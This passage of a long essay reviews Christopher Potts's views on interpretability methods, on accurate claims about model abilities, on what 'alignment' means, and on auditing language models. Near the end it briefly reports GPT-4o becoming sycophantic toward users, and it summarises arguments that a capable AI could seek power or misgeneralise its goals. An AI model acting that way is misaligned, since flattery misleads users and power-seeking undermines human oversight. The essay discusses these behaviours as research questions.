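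### Learning where to look

The methods so far require researchers to guess which neurons match which variables. For a large model the number of possible matches is more than astronomical, as Potts puts it, and the variables may not line up with individual neurons. Suppose one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b. Swapping either neuron would change both a and b. But if the researcher rotates the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis holds a and the other holds b, apart from a change of scale and sign, so the researcher can swap a alone.

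Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Potts introduces in Stanford's *Analysis NLU, Part 5* (2023), learns the rotation. Let b and s be the internal vectors for the base input and the source input, R the rotation, and P an operation that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The new vector is

b′ = Rᵀ[P R s + (I − P) R b]

The method rotates both vectors with R, takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the others from the base, and rotates the result back to get b′. It then runs the rest of the network on b′. Training adjusts R so that the outputs match the program's predictions as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed.

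In the main experiment of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a network had to determine whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs contained matching objects or both contained different ones. The researchers found a perfect alignment between the network and the variables that record whether the objects in each pair match. A search without rotation had not found this alignment. Sutter, Minder and colleagues reproduced the experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), using lists of four numbers as the objects and a network with three layers of 16 units.

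DAS also weakened one of the group's earlier findings. In the fourth screencast, Potts emphasises the word "because" when he says BERT handles hard inferences involving negation because it follows a simple program. In the fifth, he reports that DAS uncovered a more brittle solution, in which a seemingly general representation of how two words' meanings relate could be split into representations of the particular words.

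*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The method now also learns how many coordinates to swap, so the researchers no longer had to search for that number by hand. In one example, Alpaca must say whether an item priced at $5.87 costs between $10.20 and $18.70. The correct answer is no, because the price is below the lower limit. The researchers then copied in the internal value that recorded "above the lower limit" from another question, which should change the answer to yes. Potts reports that Alpaca solved the task with an intuitive algorithm that makes such comparisons. The scale excited him, because learning the alignment instead of searching for it let researchers study much larger models than before.

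### How much an alignment proves

In 2025, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a 64-page version of the theory by Geiger, Potts and nine others. Its general definition, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, summarise it, is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the program, and i is an intervention on the network. The map τ translates the network's state into the program's terms, and ω translates the intervention. Researchers should get the same result whether they intervene on the network and then translate its state, or translate the intervention and then run the program with it. The theory also covers approximate matches, which matter because real networks rarely fit a program perfectly.

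The definition does not limit how complicated the translation may be. Sutter and Minder's group proved that if any reversible translation is allowed, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that each layer keeps enough information to tell them apart and can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. A sufficiently flexible translation can then compute any variable the researcher wants from the information about the input, and choose an internal state that produces the right output.

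They also tested this by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On the puzzle about pairs, they achieved an IIA above 80% even when the network being studied had random weights. The second task was completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Here the reversible network produced a close to perfect match for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. Rotations came close to a perfect match only after the language model was fully trained.

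It has long been known that a powerful probe can itself perform the computation that researchers credit to the model. The same problem is a serious objection to causal abstraction with unlimited translations, but less so to the version Potts taught, which allows only rotations.

Geiger, Harding and Icard, two of whom co-wrote the journal paper, accept the theorem. They argue that even a contrived translation gives real control over the network, so they are still willing to say the network implements the algorithm. But they think a good explanation should also let people predict what the network will do with new inputs. They cite research in which variables located with linear methods helped predict whether a model would cope with unfamiliar versions of a task, such as the price question with amounts in Turkish lira.

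They also point out that the flexible translations were hard to learn. That was true for only one of the three algorithms in the pairs experiment, and it doesn't fit the language model results. The argument about prediction is stronger, because Sutter and Minder's group agree that their theorem doesn't guarantee that a translation will work on new inputs.

Restricting the translation doesn't remove every problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that English doesn't have, under which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. A language model represents the subject's gender in one direction of its internal space, and another direction affects whether the next verb is singular or plural. By combining the two, they could make it look as though gender controlled the verb.

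They used a rotation followed by a linear adjustment to just two coordinates. With this technique they also found an apparent "carry the one" variable in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as it added two-digit numbers. Deleting those two coordinates lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the addition hardly depended on the variable, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a deletion. The researchers also proved that a rotation alone can produce such false matches under stricter conditions.

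Potts had already taken part in a related dispute. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that an intervention can create an illusion by using directions that the rest of the network ignores. Zhengxuan Wu, Potts and others replied that using such directions isn't necessarily a fault. Parasite features are harder to defend because they join two unrelated directions. A high IIA is therefore much more convincing when the same variable also predicts behaviour on new inputs and the model does worse without it.

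### Potts's position in 2025

In 2025 Jing Huang, who co-wrote the journal paper, adapted the lecture slides for a guest lecture in CS224N, Stanford's course on NLP with deep learning. In the guest lecture, *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, she compares the same three families of methods but drops the criterion about improving models. She also asks that explanations hold for similar inputs and isolate one concept at a time.

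Her main example is a set of 300 explanations that GPT-4 wrote for individual neurons in GPT-2 XL and rated with high confidence. The explanations were mediocre descriptions of when the neurons were active, and intervening on those neurons had about as little effect as intervening on random ones.

Potts's group also published AxBench in 2025. In its tests, sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's representations into separate features, did worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts and steering outputs. Doubts about interpretability research were spreading by then. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argued that years of work had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves, and noted that Google DeepMind had made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

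In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Potts responds to six kinds of doubt. He also lists a 7 November talk with the same title, an extended version of one for a Stanford AI Lab faculty lunch. In the essay, he replies to people who think neural networks are too complex to understand that researchers built them and can study them more easily than biologists can study living things. The comparison is fair with regard to access, but researchers design only the network and the training procedure, not the solution the network learns.

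He also rejects the claim that interpretability hasn't improved models, citing examples that go back to a 2013 image classifier. Some of his other examples come from informal study of how networks behave, which he counts as interpretability. Almost any careful engineering would meet that definition, so these examples do little to support the specialised methods in his lectures.

On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. He is hopeful about the long run but writes that interpretability "has not really come close to achieving this goal yet". His example is when GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering its users and agreeing with them. As far as the public knows, people detected the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. Analysis of the model's internal mechanisms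 played no known part.

Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

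## Accurate claims, alignment and responsibility

Test results help people outside the field only if researchers describe them accurately. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) complained about researchers' habit of implying that the best systems are much weaker than they are, whereas the usual complaint is that researchers exaggerate what their systems can do. When Potts interviewed Bowman in February 2023, Potts introduced the paper as controversial, and they argued about it at some length.

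### Under-claiming

Bowman's first example is Jia and Liang's attack on SQuAD. It dates from 2017, before BERT, but researchers kept citing its results as if they described current systems. ReasoNet, one of the strongest models in the original experiment, had an F1 score of 50 when the paragraph contained one distracting sentence. XLNet, released in 2019, scored 77, with about half as many errors.

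Part of the trouble is that research lags behind the release of new models. In Bowman's random sample of ten papers analysing pretrained models at a 2021 conference, none examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five looked only at BERT. The choice of model can matter enormously. On one small test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance and the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Anyone reading the literature would see the successes of new systems next to the failures of old ones, and might conclude that the successes weren't real.

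He also objects to how people use Bender and Koller's argument about learning meaning from text. The argument depends on a definition of "meaning", but some researchers have cited it as if it were an experiment showing that models pick up biased patterns instead of understanding.

In the interview, Bowman says he was writing against an attitude among his colleagues. They treated overstating a system's abilities as close to misconduct, but thought understating them was excusable or even desirable because it countered industry hype. Bowman thinks this backfires. Suppose a company's hiring software works well for the company but is biased against some applicants. Researchers warn the managers about the bias, but also tell them that such software doesn't understand language. The managers can see that the software works, so they stop listening and ignore the accurate warning too.

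Potts agreed that the aim is accuracy, but he worried about people who trust these systems too much. He made up an email, which he said was close to real ones he gets, from someone who is using his Stanford Sentiment Treebank model to make predictions about job applications and can't get the Java program to run. The model learned from film reviews and has no information about professional life. Potts would want to tell the sender to drop the project, although he admitted this might be under-claiming, since "there's probably something that will work".

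Bowman answered that he had written the paper for other researchers, and that anyone could show rigorously why such a screening tool would go wrong. That seems right, and it weakens Potts's example, because it is accurate to tell someone that a film-review model is unfit to judge job applicants. Cases where the expert doesn't know the answer are harder. Potts suggested that researchers might have to stay silent on some of these questions, but a person who has already decided to use a system may well take silence as permission.

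Potts objected to both understating and overstating what models can do. He winced when people cited a 2017 paper to claim that models can't handle negation. He also winced at casual remarks that models had "solved" part-of-speech tagging, because such claims affect what other researchers choose to work on.

In his paper, Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the current best, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. He deliberately proposes no matching rule for successes. Developers normally try to reproduce a success in the next generation of models, so reports of success tend to stay true, whereas a failure may disappear without anyone correcting the record.

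### Negation and the legal contract

In the autumn of 2022, Bowman said on Twitter that language models were good at reasoning about negation, and Potts said they weren't. They eventually worked out that they were testing different things. Bowman gave the models little stories whose right continuation depended on a negation, while Potts asked them to reason explicitly, as a semanticist would. The models did well on Bowman's version and struggled with Potts's, so both were right.

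Bowman thought this was typical. A model could work through a new problem if the text resembled what it knew well, but fail a test designed to stress the same ability. For a practical task, the puzzle was how much of it lay inside the model's "comfort zone" and how to expand that zone.

Potts concluded, more harshly, that you couldn't trust such a model to read a legal contract, because it couldn't deduce what the clauses implied. He called it "a disastrously bad reasoner". He expected to hear soon from a lawyer hoping to use ChatGPT for contracts, and planned to explain that it struggled with that kind of language.

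By Bowman's rule, this verdict should be read as a historical claim about the models of early 2023, which were far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. The evidence came from an unusually demanding style of prompt, and neither man mentioned a test on real contracts, so the verdict was also an extrapolation. Contracts have some of the logical structure of Potts's prompts, but they are also a common kind of document with many published examples, so the models might have handled them well or badly. A lawyer choosing a model today would need results for that model on contracts like the ones in her own practice.

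### Who is listening

Potts had made a similar point about context in a keynote at ACL-IJCNLP, a major NLP conference. In *Reliable characterizations of NLP systems as a social responsibility*, Potts (2021) proposed a rule for researchers: "Do exactly what you said you would do." They should accurately describe what a dataset, model or system does and doesn't do. He presented it as the first rule of many, and set aside larger questions about which uses to approve, harmful social biases, and safety when people attack a system.

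The slides show how one claim changes as it spreads. Researchers at the conference know only that a model has beaten an estimate of human performance on SQuAD. An engineer concludes that question-answering models might now be worth trying, and an executive asks whether the company can automate its question answering. A newspaper reports that robots are better at reading than humans.

Potts thought the estimate was misleading to begin with. He described it as roughly the "average performance of harried crowdworkers doing a machine task repeatedly". His slides included Pavlick's barbecue question, which people would rather discuss than label.

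Potts wanted papers that introduce a dataset to include a section on responsible use. His example was his own Sentiment Treebank, which has nearly 12,000 sentences from film reviews. He asked whether an engineer or an executive would know if it was suitable for healthcare, literary analysis or "professional evaluations". The last use is very close to the email he imagined in 2023. Such a section would help well-intentioned people who read the paper, the group Potts had in mind, but would do little for someone who had downloaded the model without reading anything.

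The keynote also shows that calling a model "the best" is incomplete without saying how much each measure counts. A researcher who announces a single winner has made that choice for everyone else. Dynabench let users set their own weights for accuracy, speed, memory, fairness and robustness. In Potts's example, with accuracy weighted at 8 and everything else at 2, DeBERTa beat ELECTRA-large by 45.92 to 45.79. When he raised fairness to 5 and lowered speed, memory and robustness to 1, ELECTRA-large won by 46.86 to 46.70.

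### What "alignment" means, and for whom

The same problem came up when Potts asked Bowman to explain "what on earth AI alignment is". Bowman was on sabbatical at the AI company Anthropic and was setting up an alignment research group at New York University. He divided building an AI system into two parts. Developers first make the model capable by teaching it how language and the world work. They then convey to it what they want, which is the alignment part. With BERT, for example, pretraining provides the knowledge of English, and further training on NLI mostly teaches the model what the three labels mean.

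Potts replied that this was "a description of the mundane everyday practice" of building and improving systems, and that "alignment" was a confusing name for it. Bowman partly agreed. He said the ordinary term "fine-tuning" was enough for BERT, but "alignment" became useful when people thought about future systems, such as one that knew how to do everything its users wanted and still didn't do it.

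Bowman had given better reasons in the 2021 paper to think the everyday practice might stop working. A training objective that closely matches what people want in familiar situations can fail to match it in new ones. A very capable system that learned its objective slightly wrong could do enormous damage, while a BERT model that makes the same kind of mistake only produces a wrong label. Acquiring money, computing power or influence might also help a system achieve almost any goal. Bowman didn't consider any of these arguments conclusive, but they do answer the charge that alignment is only a new name for routine work, because they give reasons why the routine could fail.

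Potts's second objection was that the word doesn't specify whom the system should be aligned with. It could be people alive today, only the wealthy ones, only the poor ones, or people in the future. Each choice creates losers, and Potts felt that the technical-sounding term hid these choices from the listener.

Bowman said researchers in the area often discuss this and usually split the problem in two. Technical alignment is about making a system steerable, whoever is steering. AI governance is about who gets to steer, and what to do when a few companies own very powerful systems. He wasn't sure he completely agreed with the split, since some technical research aims to teach models particular values.

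The split meets part of the objection. A system that goes badly wrong harms rich and poor alike, and researchers can work on preventing that before anyone settles whose wishes come first. But the technical and governance questions are hard to separate in practice. As Potts told Luohan Academy in 2023, the best models learned partly from people who ranked their outputs. A company has to choose those people and tell them what to reward, so it answers part of the governance question while doing the technical work. Making models easier to steer also gives more power to whoever controls them.

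The split also depends on somebody doing the governance. When Potts asked whether the work needed lobbyists in Washington, Bowman said that policy mattered a great deal and too few people were working on it, but that he wasn't in a good position to lead such an effort. Potts laughed, because Liang had given him nearly the same answer about Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and Potts had told Liang that he wasn't volunteering either. They all had sensible reasons, but when technical researchers leave a question to governance, the companies can easily end up deciding it by default.

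Potts has since commented on AI risk, though mostly from the technical side. The Luohan Academy article reports that he couldn't rule out "some calamities". In his August 2025 essay on interpretability, he discusses safety without using the word "alignment", and advises his colleagues to "diversify away from AI safety". The advice is about where interpretability research could win over sceptics, and doesn't imply that he thinks the risks are small.

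In the summer of 2026, Potts published two blog posts on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The title of the first, which he wrote with Peter Hase, describes the subject as "a hot safety problem", and the title of the second calls its foundations "fragile". Such monitoring is a way to supervise a model, but it does not settle who should set the model's goals.

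### The standard for machines

Liang thought AI should be as reliable as ordinary computers, not just as reliable as people. He told Potts in June 2022 that AI systems were already better than people at many things, so he saw no reason to lower the standard for the abilities that matter for safety. He thought the word "intelligence" encouraged people to lower it, because they then compared machines with humans and excused mistakes that humans also make.

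It is a good reply to that excuse, but Liang had given reasons earlier in the conversation to think its target was out of reach. He said that foundation models will never be "correct by construction", because they emerge from data and nobody constructs them piece by piece.

Developers can limit the damage from mistakes. Liang thought it fairly safe to let a model choose among sentences that fit a set of approved templates. He was also reasonably comfortable with tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, as long as the programmer was paying attention. He considered open-ended chatbots quite risky and "definitely not ready for deployment at scale". OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six months later.

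### Independence and the audit

Liang had argued that a university centre could study these models for the public good because it had nothing to sell. Potts said he wanted that to be true but had doubts about himself. Technology companies funded research at Stanford and hired its students, and he worried that his students' job prospects affected what he was willing to say in public.

Liang agreed that this was a tough question. He compared the centre's approach to that of security researchers, who tell a company privately about a flaw in its software, give it time to fix the problem, and go public if it does nothing.

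Potts then described a hypothetical case that he said would be the real test of the centre's independence. A company that has invested heavily in a model gives the centre access to it in good faith. The centre finds that the model isn't safe to release, and perhaps that nobody can fix it. The deadline passes, and the company can't or won't withdraw the model.

Liang said it would be interesting when it came up. He pointed out that companies know far more than outsiders about the harm their systems do, and called for more transparency and shared norms about releasing models. These are reasonable points, but he didn't say that the centre would publish. The comparison with software is also weakest in this case, because a company can usually patch a security flaw and keep its product, whereas here the only remedy is to give the product up. And since the centre needs the company's permission to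 look at the model, an auditor who goes public may not get access to the next model.

In 2022 the centre had no staff for audits. Liang thought it could build a team, but he would want to examine the whole system and how people used it, not only the model. Potts compared this to judging a truck, which nobody can declare safe without knowing what it is for, and Liang added that it might have to drive through snow or up a big hill. Auditors would therefore need records of real use, which conflicts with users' privacy.

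The centre was also building a large benchmark to measure accuracy, bias, robustness and other qualities on the same tasks. Potts expected companies to boast about their results and use them as proof of responsible behaviour. Liang said there would be no certificate and the benchmark covered only a tiny part of what the models could do.

Even complete honesty is a limited safeguard, because Potts's first rule requires a developer to disclose a problem such as missing consent, but not to do anything about it. The standard form for documenting a dataset has a question about whether the people in it consented to the use of their data. Potts could fairly confidently answer yes for his own recent datasets, but for the training data of a large language model the truthful answer is no. He asked whether the field would quietly tolerate that. Liang saw no way to get consent for every web page, and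 mentioned partial remedies such as synthetic data, or smaller models that look things up in sources whose owners have agreed.

### Contracts and guidelines

Shortly before the interview, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs had published joint guidelines for releasing language models. The companies promised to prohibit misuse, make their models safer and involve the wider community. Liang thought the statement was well meant but short on detail, and he wanted firm commitments, such as a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

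Potts was more interested in what happens when something goes wrong. Suppose a model passes every agreed test, and a customer's product built on it then sends out spam or something hateful. The company that sold the model says the customer must have misused it, while the customer says the product was faulty and the company didn't test it properly. Guidelines can't settle this because nobody can enforce them, so Potts thought the important decisions would be made in contracts and terms of service. He suggested that researchers try to establish norms for what those contracts may contain.

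Liang found a contract hard to word because its terms must be specific enough for someone to check. A few principles can describe most of what traditional software does, but a language model will attempt tasks that nobody has thought of yet. He wanted something like a nutrition label, but expected companies to work on whatever it measured and neglect the rest.

Potts is right that an enforceable promise is worth more than a voluntary one, but relying on contracts has two problems. Courts enforce contracts, and Potts has said he was nervous about the legal system deciding who is responsible, because its decisions could be unpredictable for technologists. Contracts also mainly protect the people who sign them. The job applicant whom a film-review model rejects has no agreement with the developer and may never learn that the model was involved. Protecting her would require legal duties that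 apply whatever the company and its customer have agreed.

Someone also has to decide what counts as misuse. Potts imagined using a model to spread what he considered vital information about world events, and someone else calling it spam and demanding that the company shut it down. Liang compared this to moderating content on social media and expected the results to be imperfect. The company that wrote the terms of service usually decides first, so Potts's question about whose wishes count applies to contracts as much as to alignment.
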